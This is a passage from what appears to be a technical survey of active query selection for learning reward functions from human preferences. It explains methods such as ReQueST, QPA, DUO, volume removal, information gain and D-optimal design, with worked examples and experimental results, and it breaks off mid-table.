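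In the version with the edge, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than conventional reinforcement learning, in which the agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All of the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The trained ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, the conventional agent three, and a random agent one.

Image quality was a major weakness. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to give a score of zero when they couldn't tell what was happening, so some labels reflected the simulator's quality instead of the agent's behaviour.

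Rahtz and colleagues also found that a reward model's error on held-out clips predicted the agent's performance poorly. They suspect this was partly because neither random clips nor clips with very high or low predicted rewards necessarily resembled what the deployed agent would encounter. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. But none of the comparison agents learned from random clips alone, so the study can't show how much the optimised clips helped.

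A person can also generate the trajectories instead of the optimiser. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, object that ReQueST requires a lot of computation and keeps the person in a long cycle of labelling and retraining. In their method, someone drives a car in a learned simulator for a few minutes, deliberately driving unsafely some of the time. The system then picks random pairs of clips from those drives, and the person says which clip is better and whether safety was the reason.

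In experiments with real users, generating trajectories from people's drives took significantly less computation than other methods, and in some cases the resulting agent also drove better. In initial tests, other ways of sampling clips from the drives were not significantly better than choosing at random. The drivers understood the task, so their drives already covered a useful variety of situations. But an optimiser may find dangers that no driver thought to include.

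### Staying near the current policy

A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, and the policy changes as the system learns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that a query is wasted if it improves the reward function only for situations the current policy may never reach.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that carefully chosen queries often do little better than random ones because they aren't relevant to what the agent is currently learning. In their example, a robot is learning to pick up blocks. Whether it should harm people is an important question, but the answer doesn't help it grasp anything. In a small navigation task, the clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most tended to lie outside the area the agent was visiting at the time.

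Their method, QPA, makes three changes to the usual training procedure:

1. It keeps a separate store of the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten, and picks pairs of clips from it at random.
2. It takes half of the experience for training the policy from the same store.
3. It cuts each pair that has an answer into many shorter pairs and gives them the same answer.

The first change directs the questions towards what the system is doing now. The second makes the policy learn more from the situations in which the reward model is now most accurate. As a rough justification, the researchers give a bound on the error in the system's estimate of how much reward its policy will earn:

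error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the average error of the learned reward in the situations that the policy visits, α is any further error in adding up future rewards, and γ is the discount factor from the previous section. If γ is 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 contributes up to 1 to the bound. Reward errors in situations that the policy never visits contribute nothing. However, the bound applies only to the current policy, and comparing that policy with a better one may require accurate rewards in situations that the current policy never visits.

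The table compares QPA with PEBBLE, a widely used method, and SURF, which extends PEBBLE by labelling some pairs itself. PEBBLE and SURF both choose the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most, from a store of 100 trajectories. The figures are means and standard deviations over five runs. In each run, a script answered the queries according to the true reward.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Training on the true reward |
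|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
| Opening a door (% success) | 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 | 100 ± 0 |

QPA did best on all four tasks, although some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Choosing at random from recent behaviour worked better than choosing by disagreement from a larger store. The table doesn't isolate this change from the other two, but in a separate test, adding only the new source of queries to PEBBLE improved its results considerably on three walking and running tasks. Taking 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from older trajectories made its results worse. In a small test with 100 answers from two people, QPA again learned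 more than PEBBLE from the same number of answers.

A system that learns only from recordings can't collect new trajectories, so *OPRIDE* (2026) looks for the recorded clips that would be most informative about the best policy.

### DUO

QPA discards old trajectories even if the current policy might well repeat them. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, keep the full store and measure how well each trajectory matches the current policy π:

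O(τ) = Σ log π(action | state)

The sum is higher when the current policy would be more likely to take the same actions in the same states. DUO converts the sum into a number of standard deviations above the average for the store, then samples trajectories in proportion to that number. Suppose the average is −100 and the standard deviation is 20. A trajectory at −60 is two standard deviations above average and one at −80 is one above, so DUO is twice as likely to sample the first. A trajectory at −110 is below average, so DUO never samples it.

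DUO ("diverse, uncertain, on-policy") pairs clips from the sampled trajectories and drops the pairs on which every ensemble member predicts the same answer. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the ensemble's highest and lowest predictions, then removes near-duplicates. "On-policy" here means typical of the current policy.

Feng and colleagues tested DUO on seven simulated walking and robot arm tasks, with five runs of each. It beat QPA, PEBBLE and three other methods on most of them, though QPA did slightly better on cheetah running. All the methods learned to open a door about equally well, but DUO needed only about 2,760 answers, while the others used nearly all the answers they were allowed. Removing any of DUO's three components worsened its results.

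DUO also spread its questions over more of the training, because it often asked fewer at a time. When the other methods' questions were spread out, their results on four-legged walking improved but DUO still did better, so timing explains only part of its lead. When the simulated person sometimes gave wrong answers, DUO did slightly worse than QPA.

In a test, one real person answered 150 questions for each method to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot succeeded in all ten trials after training with DUO, but hardly ever stood up after training with PEBBLE. DUO has so far been applied only to control tasks, and Feng and colleagues leave language models to future work.

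Neither QPA nor DUO can ask about something the system has never done. One of the baselines that failed in ReQueST's navigation test also asked about its current policy's behaviour, and nothing in that behaviour led it to ask about the trap. In experiments where the environment stayed the same, QPA and DUO did well, and ReQueST had no advantage in navigation. A robot that will keep working in familiar rooms can therefore concentrate on questions about its current behaviour. If it will move to a new building, or if its first mistake could injure someone, it should also ask about some situations it has never encountered.

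## Scoring queries by disagreement between candidates

A system with a pool of possible queries has to rank them, and ranking by disagreement takes the least computation. Each candidate reward function scores both trajectories in every pair, and the system asks about the pair on which the candidates differ most. It doesn't have to work out what it would learn from each answer or what it would do afterwards. But researchers use "disagreement" for several different quantities, which can lead to very different queries.

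### What counts as disagreement

Under candidate k, let gₖ be the reward gap for a query and pₖ = σ(βgₖ) the probability that the person picks A. A bar over a letter means the average across candidates.

*Reward variance* measures how much the candidates differ about the size of the gap:

reward variance = average of (gₖ − ḡ)²

*Answer variance* measures how much they differ about what the person will say:

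answer variance = average of (pₖ − p̄)²

*Vote split* ignores the size of the gap. Each candidate votes for the trajectory it scores higher, and v is the share of votes for A:

vote split = v(1 − v)

Answer variance and vote split can't exceed 0.25, while reward variance has no upper limit.

The table applies all three to the mug robot, with five equally likely candidates and β = 1. The numbers are invented. The one-sided query compares a path that skims past someone's face with one that keeps well clear. The contested query compares a path that has ten centimetres more clearance with one that is two seconds faster. The near-identical query compares two paths that differ by a centimetre.

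| Query | Reward gaps | Reward variance | Answer variance | Vote split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 6, 7, 8, 9, 20 | 26 | 0.0000008 | 0 |
| Contested | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Near-identical | −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

(A gap of zero counts as half a vote for each side.)

Reward variance is highest for the one-sided query. The candidates disagree about how much better A is, but they all give it at least a 99.7% chance of being picked, so the expected answer would teach the system almost nothing. Answer variance is highest for the contested query. If the person picks A there, the probability of the candidate with a gap of 2 rises from 0.20 to 0.35, and that of the candidate with a gap of −2 falls to 0.05. The same answer to the near-identical query would raise the top candidate's probability only to 0.22. Vote split is the same for the contested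 and near-identical queries because it depends only on which trajectory each candidate ranks higher.

When all the gaps are small, reward variance and answer variance rank queries in nearly the same order. Near zero, σ is almost a straight line with a slope of 1/4, so with β = 1 the answer variance is about a sixteenth of the reward variance. The rankings diverge at large gaps, where σ flattens out and an extra ten points of reward hardly changes the predicted answer. In a linear model, doubling every feature difference between A and B quadruples the reward variance. This is the reason for the worry about extreme cases, which applies much more to reward variance than to the other two scores.

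Reward variance also depends on the scale of each candidate's rewards. Suppose the last candidate's rewards are 2.5 times as large as the others' for no meaningful reason. Dividing them by 2.5 reduces its gap of 20 to 8 and its gap of 2 to 0.8. The reward variance is then 1.04 for the one-sided query and 1.27 for the contested one, so the ranking reverses. To address this problem, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) puts the scores that a set of AI judges give the same responses on a common scale before measuring disagreement. It fits the conversion on data that it doesn't use for selecting prompts, training or evaluation.

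### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed a score for linear reward functions called *volume removal*. It picks the query that maximises

min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

where w is a set of weights and E averages over the system's current belief about them. The "volume" removed is the share of the total probability that an answer takes away under Bayes' rule, before the rescaling step. Taking the smaller of the two shares guards against a question that removes a lot only if the person gives an unlikely answer. With the two candidates from the first section, a pick of A removes 0.43 and a pick of B removes 0.57, so the score is 0.43. The maximum is 0.5.

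When the reward is linear in the features, the possible weights w fill a ball of radius 1. A query comparing A and B has a feature difference ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) and a reward gap w·ψ, so the weights that give A and B equal reward lie on a plane through the centre of the ball. Weights on one side of the plane give A the higher reward, and those on the other side give B the higher reward. A perfectly reliable answer would rule out the weights on one side. A noisy answer only makes those weights less probable, with the largest effect far from the plane. After several answers, most of the probability lies in a wedge, and the best next query is one whose plane divides that probability evenly.

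The main experiments used a simulated car on a road with one other vehicle. Each query fixed the starting positions and the other vehicle's movements, then showed two ways the car could drive from there. The reward function had five features: distance from the edge of the road, position in the lane, speed, heading and distance from the other vehicle. A simulated person answered according to hidden weights, and the researchers measured how closely the learned weights pointed in the same direction as the hidden ones.

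Constructing new queries by volume removal led to faster learning than two alternatives. One drew a random traffic situation and two sets of weights from the current belief, then showed the best drive under each set. The other used the volume-removal score but searched a fixed set of queries. When the researchers let the system choose feature differences directly, without finding drives that produced them, choosing queries by volume removal still helped, but constructing new ones no longer did.

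Sadigh and colleagues also had real people answer ten questions each, and used the answers to update a preset starting belief about the reward weights. People preferred drives generated from the learned weights to drives generated from altered ones. But the learned weights were very similar for most people, so it isn't clear that the method captured individual preferences.

Ignoring errors in sampling and searching, picking the best question each time is also guaranteed to remove at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy would with about a third as many questions. This guarantee is reassuring only if removing volume is the same as learning the reward function.

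### The identical pair

It isn't. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score. If p̄ is the average probability that the candidates give to A, a pick of A removes 1 − p̄ of the volume and a pick of B removes p̄. The expected removal is therefore

p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

which peaks at 0.5 when p̄ is 0.5. (Maximising the smaller of the two removals gives the same ranking.) If A and B are identical, every reward gap is zero and every candidate gives A a probability of 0.5, so the score is at its peak. Whatever the person answers, the probability of every candidate halves. Bayes' rule then rescales them all to exactly where they started.

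The problem is that p̄ can be 0.5 for two unrelated reasons. Half the candidates may be sure of A and the other half sure of B, or all of them may expect the person to guess. The following identity separates the two:

p̄(1 − p̄) = answer variance + average of pₖ(1 − pₖ)

The last term is the noise in the answer, averaged over the candidates. For the contested query above, the total of 0.25 consists of 0.08 of disagreement and 0.17 of noise. The total is almost all noise for the near-identical query and entirely noise for an identical pair. Volume removal gives all three the same score. It also can't choose a sensible first question on its own, because if the initial belief is spread evenly over the ball, every query has a p̄ of exactly 0.5, since each set of weights that favours A has an opposite set that favours B equally strongly.

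Volume removal can also fail when the trajectories are only nearly identical. In an example from the same paper, a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and starts with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the person's favourite. Volume removal suggests comparing 4.9 with 5.1. A perfect answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but nobody can see the difference, so the actual answer is close to random.

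*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) illustrates how the highest-scoring queries cluster near the centre of the space of feature differences, where trajectories A and B are most alike, rather than at its extremes.

Bıyık and colleagues suggest that volume removal worked because the search for the best query usually gets stuck at a more informative query before reaching an identical pair. A computational shortcut may also have helped. To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the probability of the person's answer with min(1, exp(gap)), where the gap is positive if the answer agrees with the candidate. If a system also uses this formula in the score, an identical pair removes nothing, and pairs with larger gaps remove more. That would stop the score from favoring identical pairs but bring back the pull towards extremes.

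This failure also occurs in practice. In simulations of four tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that volume removal led to more wrong answers than random queries did. They also ran user studies in which 15 people judged simulated driving and ball-tossing, and 12 judged a robot arm. For each task, each person answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, shuffled together. Information gain corrects the flaw by subtracting the expected noise. People rated the volume-removal questions as harder in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also said significantly more often that they couldn't tell the options in those questions apart.

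Letting people answer "about equal" helps only a little. With the simulation settings, a person shown an identical pair would say "about equal" 46% of the time and pick each side 27% of the time. Volume removal now scores queries highest when their three answers are equally likely, so the identical pair no longer gets the top score. But that pair still removes an expected 0.64 of the volume, and the maximum is 0.67.

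### Disagreement in deep reinforcement learning

Volume removal needs a probability distribution over weights, which is hard to maintain for a neural network. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* instead used an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the answers. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show people and kept those on which the networks' predictions varied most. The clips lasted one or two seconds. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 answers performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games required thousands of answers, and the results were more mixed.

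The researchers then tested picking queries at random. They used simulated answers, with 700 answers and five runs for each robotics task and 5,500 answers and three runs for each game. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made performance worse. They call the disagreement score a crude approximation and say that ideally they would have used decision value. The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When all the answers came from the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on indefinitely.

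The ensemble's small size may be part of the explanation. Three networks can only vote 3–0 or 2–1, so counting votes can't rank the pairs on which they split. The variance of their predicted probabilities gives a finer ranking, but a variance estimated from three networks is very rough.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to test such choices against simulated people with various flaws. One always answers correctly, and another follows the usual response model with β = 1. The others each differ from the perfect one in a single way:

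- giving the wrong answer 10% of the time
- skipping a query if neither clip is good enough
- answering "equally preferable" if the reward gap is below a threshold
- paying more attention to the end of a clip than to its beginning

Experiments with PEBBLE, later used as a baseline for QPA and DUO, compared ways of choosing queries on a four-legged walking task, with ten runs each. Choosing by ensemble disagreement and choosing by the entropy of a single network's predicted answer both worked better than choosing at random. Picking pairs to cover the range of behaviour as widely as possible was slower and did no better than random.

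The single network's performance complicates the case for disagreement, because it has no other candidates to compare and scores queries by its own entropy. That entropy is highest when the network predicts that either clip is equally likely to be preferred, so a pair of identical clips gets the maximum score. Perhaps the network did well because it chose from randomly drawn pairs of real clips, which were rarely identical. A search that constructs its own queries could produce identical pairs.

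Close comparisons were also more useful than the plate example suggests. With 2,000 queries and a simulated person who could answer "equally preferable", choosing by uncertainty produced more ties than the other methods, but the agents performed better. A reliable report of a tie is informative because it rules out every reward function that gives the two trajectories very different rewards. However, the simulated person always recognised a tie, whereas a real person might guess. Lee and colleagues found that wrong answers often hurt performance badly, and that the effects of design choices varied between tasks.

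### The same score with different candidates

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested scoring queries by vote split on recorded data, where the system can't try out new behaviour. They represented the candidate reward functions with either an ensemble or dropout. The simulated answers always agreed with the true reward.

They first checked whether the learned reward mattered. On many standard datasets, copying the recorded behaviour was enough, so an agent trained with a reward of zero everywhere did about as well as one trained on the true reward. A bad reward function would go unnoticed on those datasets. The table covers the five datasets they chose for their main comparison, where agents trained with uninformative rewards did noticeably worse. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches training on the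 true reward, and each score is an average of three runs.

| Dataset | Random queries | Ensemble, vote split | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, vote split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 |
| Cheetah running | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen tasks | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 |

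Vote split with an ensemble beat random queries on four of the five. Random queries did best on traffic merging, although the paper's discussion credits vote split with all five. Across all 16 datasets tested, vote split with an ensemble beat random queries on 14, but some of the margins were tiny, and three runs are too few to be sure of them. With dropout instead of an ensemble, vote split did worse than random queries on 11 of the 16.

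How a system represents its candidate reward functions can matter at least as much as how it scores their disagreement. If the candidates differ for reasons unrelated to what the person wants, the system will use its questions on those differences.

Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot in which six people each answered 100 random queries about a maze. The system then learned from a selection of these answers. Vote split with an ensemble again did best, and its agent earned a reward of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for an agent trained on the true reward.

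### More recent versions

Some later work on robot control, such as DUO, has kept disagreement but restricted which pairs it can choose from.

For language models, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use disagreement to decide which prompts need an outside label. The model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each member of an ensemble votes for its favourite. The score is the *vote entropy*,

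vote entropy = −Σ vⱼ log vⱼ

where vⱼ is the share of votes for response j. This extends vote split to more than two options. If five members agree, the score is 0, and if they pick five different responses it is log 5, or about 1.61. Prompts with high scores go to the outside labeller. For the rest, the ensemble supplies the label itself, and the system uses it to train the language model but not the ensemble.

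The method then uses a different kind of disagreement to pick the pair of responses. The first response is the favourite of one randomly chosen ensemble member. The second is the one whose reward gap from the first varies most across the ensemble. Before this step, a filter removes pairs if the members' average uncertainty about the answer is above 0.6, on a scale where a coin flip is 0.69.

If the three invented mug queries were competing pairs, the filter would remove the near-identical one, which scores 0.69, but keep both the contested one (0.52) and the one-sided one (less than 0.01). Ranking the remaining two by reward variance would then put the one-sided query first, with a score of 26 against 2 for the contested one. Such lopsided pairs may be rare in practice, because all 20 responses come from the same model.

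In a test with a language model of about a billion parameters, using vote entropy to choose which prompts to label worked better than choosing the same share at random in all three runs, though the labels came from a reward model instead of people. Both versions picked their pairs by the same rule, so the result supports vote entropy as a way to choose prompts but doesn't show whether reward variance is a good way to choose pairs. Removing the filter made performance slightly worse in the second half of training.

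## Scoring queries by expected information about the reward

Information gain avoids the flaw in volume removal. It takes the total uncertainty about the person's answer and subtracts the part expected to come from the person guessing, which leaves only the part that comes from not knowing the reward function.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Information gain is awkward to compute directly as the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward function. The system would have to update every candidate for each possible answer to each possible query. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut, because for any reward function and answer

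P(R | answer) / P(R) = P(answer | R) / P(answer)

The average logarithm of the left side, over all reward functions and answers, is the information gain. The average logarithm of the right side must be the same number, which gives

information gain(Q) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | R)]

The first term is the system's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward function were known, which Bıyık and colleagues describe as the person's own uncertainty. In the first mug example, the system gives A an average probability of 0.57, so its uncertainty is 0.98 bits. The person's uncertainty is 0.53 bits under the clearance candidate and 0.84 under the speed candidate, or 0.68 on average. The difference is 0.30 bits, as before.

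In practice the system estimates the score from a sample of candidates. If candidate k predicts A with probability pₖ, and p̄ is the average prediction, then

information gain ≈ average of [pₖ log₂(pₖ / p̄) + (1 − pₖ) log₂((1 − pₖ) / (1 − p̄))]

The estimate becomes exact as the number of candidates grows, and it takes about as much computation as volume removal. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* calls information gain the state of the art for reward functions with few parameters.

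The table applies the formula to the invented queries from the previous section, and adds an identical pair. All figures are in bits.

| Query | Reward gaps | System's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 6, 7, 8, 9, 20 | 0.00906 | 0.00833 | 0.00073 |
| Contested | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Near-identical | −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
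| Identical | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The identical pair now gets the lowest possible score instead of the highest. The one-sided query also scores close to zero, although reward variance ranked it first. A query scores well only when candidates confidently predict different answers. Such queries are also easy for the person to answer, whichever candidate is right.

In the plate example, suppose the reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the person's favourite speed, and β is 1. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second, as volume removal suggested, has an information gain of 0.007 bits. The gain is 0.74 bits for 2.5 and 7.5, and 0.76 for 0 and 10. Widening a very close pair therefore adds a lot of information, but once most answers are nearly certain given the favourite speed, widening it further adds almost none.

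### Tests in simulation and with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks:

- controlling a simple mathematical system with six state variables
- driving near another car
- tossing an object into a basket
- moving a Fetch robot's arm among obstacles

For each task, the researchers simulated people with 100 different sets of reward weights and chose queries from a pool of 500,000 random pairs. In all four tasks, information gain brought the learned weights closer to the true ones with fewer questions. The result held when the system constructed its own queries, though the researchers left the Fetch task out of that test because it took too much computation. Information gain also led to slightly fewer wrong answers than random queries did, especially among the early questions.

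The simulations also tested an "About Equal" option. It requires a response model with a threshold δ, roughly the smallest reward gap that the person notices:

P(A) = σ(gap − δ)

P(B) = σ(−gap − δ)

P(about equal) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

With δ = 1 and a gap of 1 in favour of A, the person picks A 50% of the time, says "about equal" 38% of the time and picks B 12% of the time. At a gap of 3, the figures are 88%, 10% and 2%. A pair of identical trajectories still has no information gain, because every candidate reward function predicts the same three probabilities.

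The "about equal" option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning with both scores, but information gain still performed better. To find out why the option helped, the researchers discarded the "about equal" answers and skipped those queries. Learning slowed in driving, tossing and the Fetch task, so the answers were useful for more than preventing mistakes. The option also helped when the system didn't know δ and had to allow for different values.

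The evidence from real people is narrower. The driving and tossing participants rated the questions and also saw the best trajectory under each learned reward function. They significantly preferred the trajectory from the reward function learned through information gain. The Fetch participants didn't make this final comparison, again because of the computation involved. Neither study included random questions, so the results show that information gain beats volume removal with people, but not that it beats asking at random.

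### Fisher information

Information gain takes into account every reward function the system currently treats as possible. *Fisher information*, an older statistical measure, is based on a single estimate of the reward function. It measures how sharply the probability of an answer would change if that estimate were slightly different.

Suppose the system has estimated a reward function but is unsure of its scale, s. A query with an estimated gap of d then has a true gap of s × d, and the person picks the better trajectory with probability p = σ(sd) when β = 1. Near s = 1, p changes at a rate of d × p(1 − p). Squaring that rate and dividing by the variance of the answer, which is p(1 − p), gives

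Fisher information about the scale = d² × p(1 − p)

A change of scale alters a large gap more than a small one, so the first factor grows with d. But the answer also becomes more predictable as d grows, so the second factor shrinks, eventually much faster than the first grows. The product peaks near d = 2.4, where the person picks the better trajectory 92% of the time.

The table compares this with information gain in two invented situations. In the first, the gap is equally likely to be +d or −d, so only its direction is uncertain. In the second, it is equally likely to be 0.5d or 1.5d, so only its size is uncertain.

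| Gap d | Fisher information about the scale | Information gain, direction unknown | Information gain, direction known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 2.4 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

When the direction is known, information gain rises and falls much as Fisher information does. Asking about a wide gap then reveals little, since the person will almost certainly give the expected answer. When the direction is unknown, a wide gap is ideal because one nearly error-free answer settles the direction. Fisher information does not capture this benefit because it accounts only for small changes to the estimate, not for one as large as going from +8 to −8.

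Fisher information penalises the system's estimate of the gap, which may be wrong. If the estimate were halfway between +8 and −8, it would be zero and there would be no penalty.

With several features, Fisher information becomes a matrix:

I(Q) = p(1 − p) × ψψᵀ

where ψ is the difference in features between A and B. The system adds up the matrices of all the queries it is considering for a batch. The inverse of the total approximates how uncertain the weights will be after the person answers. *D-optimal design* picks the queries that give the total the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

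The determinant is higher when queries test different features. Suppose two queries both differ by 1 in clearance and not at all in speed, with p = 0.5. The total has 0.5 in the clearance entry and 0 elsewhere, so its determinant is zero, because neither query gives information about the speed weight. If one query tests only clearance and the other tests only speed, the clearance and speed entries are both 0.25 and the determinant is 0.0625.

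Liu and colleagues conclude that a comparison is informative when the trajectories' features differ a lot but the answer is still uncertain. In the mug example, that might be a comparison between a path with far more clearance and a much faster one, if the advantages roughly cancel out. Choosing queries by Fisher information therefore discourages large reward gaps, but it doesn't discourage trajectories with extreme features.

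### Moderate gaps and broad coverage

In *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) apply D-optimal design to language models. They argue that a good set of comparisons covers a wide range of responses and uses pairs with moderate reward gaps. They compare a pair with a large gap to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

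Their reward model is a small neural network that takes a language model's representation of a prompt and response as input. Its final layer is linear, so they use the outputs of the layer before it as the features. After each batch of answers, they retrain the whole network and recompute the features. Searching every possible batch for the largest determinant would take too long, so they estimate how much each pair contributes to the determinant when all pairs are included, and keep the pairs that contribute most.

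They tested eight ways of choosing pairs, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. In each round, the system drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a random pool of 20,000. Two versions of D-optimal design, one of which also took earlier comparisons into account, did best. Reward models trained on the pairs they chose ranked test responses more accurately and picked better responses from sets of 500, and the results varied less over five runs.

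Three of the losing methods help explain why D-optimal design won:

- Maximum difference picks the pairs with the widest predicted reward gaps.
- Entropy sampling picks the pairs whose predicted answers are closest to 50–50.
- The design-matrix method seeks variety in the features and ignores the predicted answers.

The design-matrix score is the D-optimal score without the factor p(1 − p), so D-optimal design's lead over it is good evidence that avoiding lopsided pairs helps. D-optimal design also outperforms entropy sampling, which suggests that picking close pairs isn't enough without variety.

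D-optimal design also beat BatchBALD, which estimates the information gain of a whole batch. This doesn't show that Fisher information is the better score, because BatchBALD needs a distribution over the whole network, while D-optimal design considers only uncertainty in the last layer. Shen and colleagues suggest that this simplification may explain why their method was more stable. If the beliefs were Gaussian, the version of D-optimal design that counts earlier comparisons would maximise information gain, since the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on the determinant of its covariance.

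Comparing responses to different prompts made every method more efficient, and entropy sampling gained the most. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also improved D-optimal design. All the answers came from other reward models, so the experiments don't show how well the methods work when people make mistakes. The results also depend on the last layer's features being informative. Liu and colleagues caution that researchers have not fully studied how well such local approximations work for deep networks.

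### Asking until the direction is clear

D-optimal design chooses questions to estimate the whole reward function precisely. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that this wastes questions if the aim is to know which option the person prefers in each pair. Once we can confidently predict that the person prefers A to B, we don't need to estimate by how much.

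Suppose it estimates one reward gap as 5, give or take 3, and another as 0.2, give or take 0.5. (The numbers are invented.) The first estimate is less precise, but the whole range from 2 to 8 favours A. The second range runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so the direction is still open. Zhao and Jun's simpler method scores each query by

margin of error − size of the estimated gap

and asks about the pair with the highest score. The first pair scores −2 and the second 0.3, so it asks about the second.

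They prove how many queries this can save in a simple case with d independent features, where each query tests the weight of one feature. All the weights are 1 except the last, which has a small value ε. A method that considers only precision keeps querying every feature until it has settled the hardest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² queries. Their method stops querying the easy features early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 200 queries instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

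A second, more elaborate method comes with a general guarantee. It works in rounds:

1. Ask some initial questions, spread out to cover the features evenly.
2. Plan a batch that best shrinks the margins of error of the undecided pairs.
3. Collect the answers and update the estimated reward function.
4. Drop the pairs whose estimated gaps are clearly different from zero, then return to step 2 until none are left.
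5. Ask all the questions from these rounds again, and fit the final reward function to the new answers.

The last step is needed because the usual margins of error aren't valid when earlier answers influenced the choice of questions. With high probability, the final reward function ranks every pair correctly. The number of questions depends on how hard the particular set of pairs is, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case.

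Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit on how many questions any equally reliable method needs. The main difficulty term in their bound is within a factor of 1/(8κ) of that limit, where κ = σ(B)(1 − σ(B)) and B is the largest true reward gap. The factor is 1.2 if no gap exceeds 2, but about 370 if gaps can reach 8, so the guarantee is much weaker when some pairs have large gaps. The method also needs to know in advance roughly how large the gaps can be.

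They tested the simpler method on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, using a linear reward function on top of a fixed 2-billion-parameter language model. The method asked for 50 labels at a time, and the results are averages over 50 runs. It predicted held-out preferences better than all five baselines. D-optimal design was strong early but then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the queries with the smallest estimated reward gaps, started slowly and nearly caught up by the end. The learned reward functions were also used to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models evaluated the choices. The method again did better than every baseline, but its lead over D-optimal design was small and some of the differences could have been due to chance.

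An artificial test of the second method shows how concentrating on close pairs can go wrong. Of its 100 pairs, 60 had wide gaps and varied features, while 40 had narrow gaps and features that differed very little from pair to pair. Uncertainty sampling concentrated its questions on the narrow-gap pairs and learned little about the other features, so many of the wide-gap pairs remained uncertain. After 20,000 answers, the second method had settled more pairs than any baseline.

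Getting every direction right is a demanding goal, though. It gives a mistake about a near-tie the same weight as a mistake about a large gap, which would usually be much worse for the person.

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, also focus on undecided comparisons. Their method is for robots that physically assist people, and such a system can't be sure how a setting will affect someone until that person tries it. The method scores each possible test by how much it should reduce uncertainty across a set of undecided comparisons, not just the one being tested.

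Across 30 simulated users, reaching a 10% error rate took about 958 random queries, 563 chosen by information gain, and 413 chosen by the new method. Many of the test pairs had small gaps. On pairs with at least moderate gaps, the new method needed about 50 queries.

Information gain helped overall, but it did worse than random queries on the test pairs with the widest gaps and when there were the most outcomes to learn about. Park and Collins think that with many outcomes, it tends to pick queries from regions with little data, where the candidates differ only because of how they extrapolate. No real users have tested the method yet.

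### When the response model is wrong

All these scores rely on the response model to predict how people will answer. If that model is wrong, the system may choose poor questions and draw wrong conclusions about the reward from the answers.

Suppose the system assumes β = 10 when the person's true β is 1, and it is choosing between two queries. In the close query, the reward gap is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5. In the wide query, the gap is +3 with 80% probability and −3 with 20%.

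| Query | Information gain if β = 10 | Information gain if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
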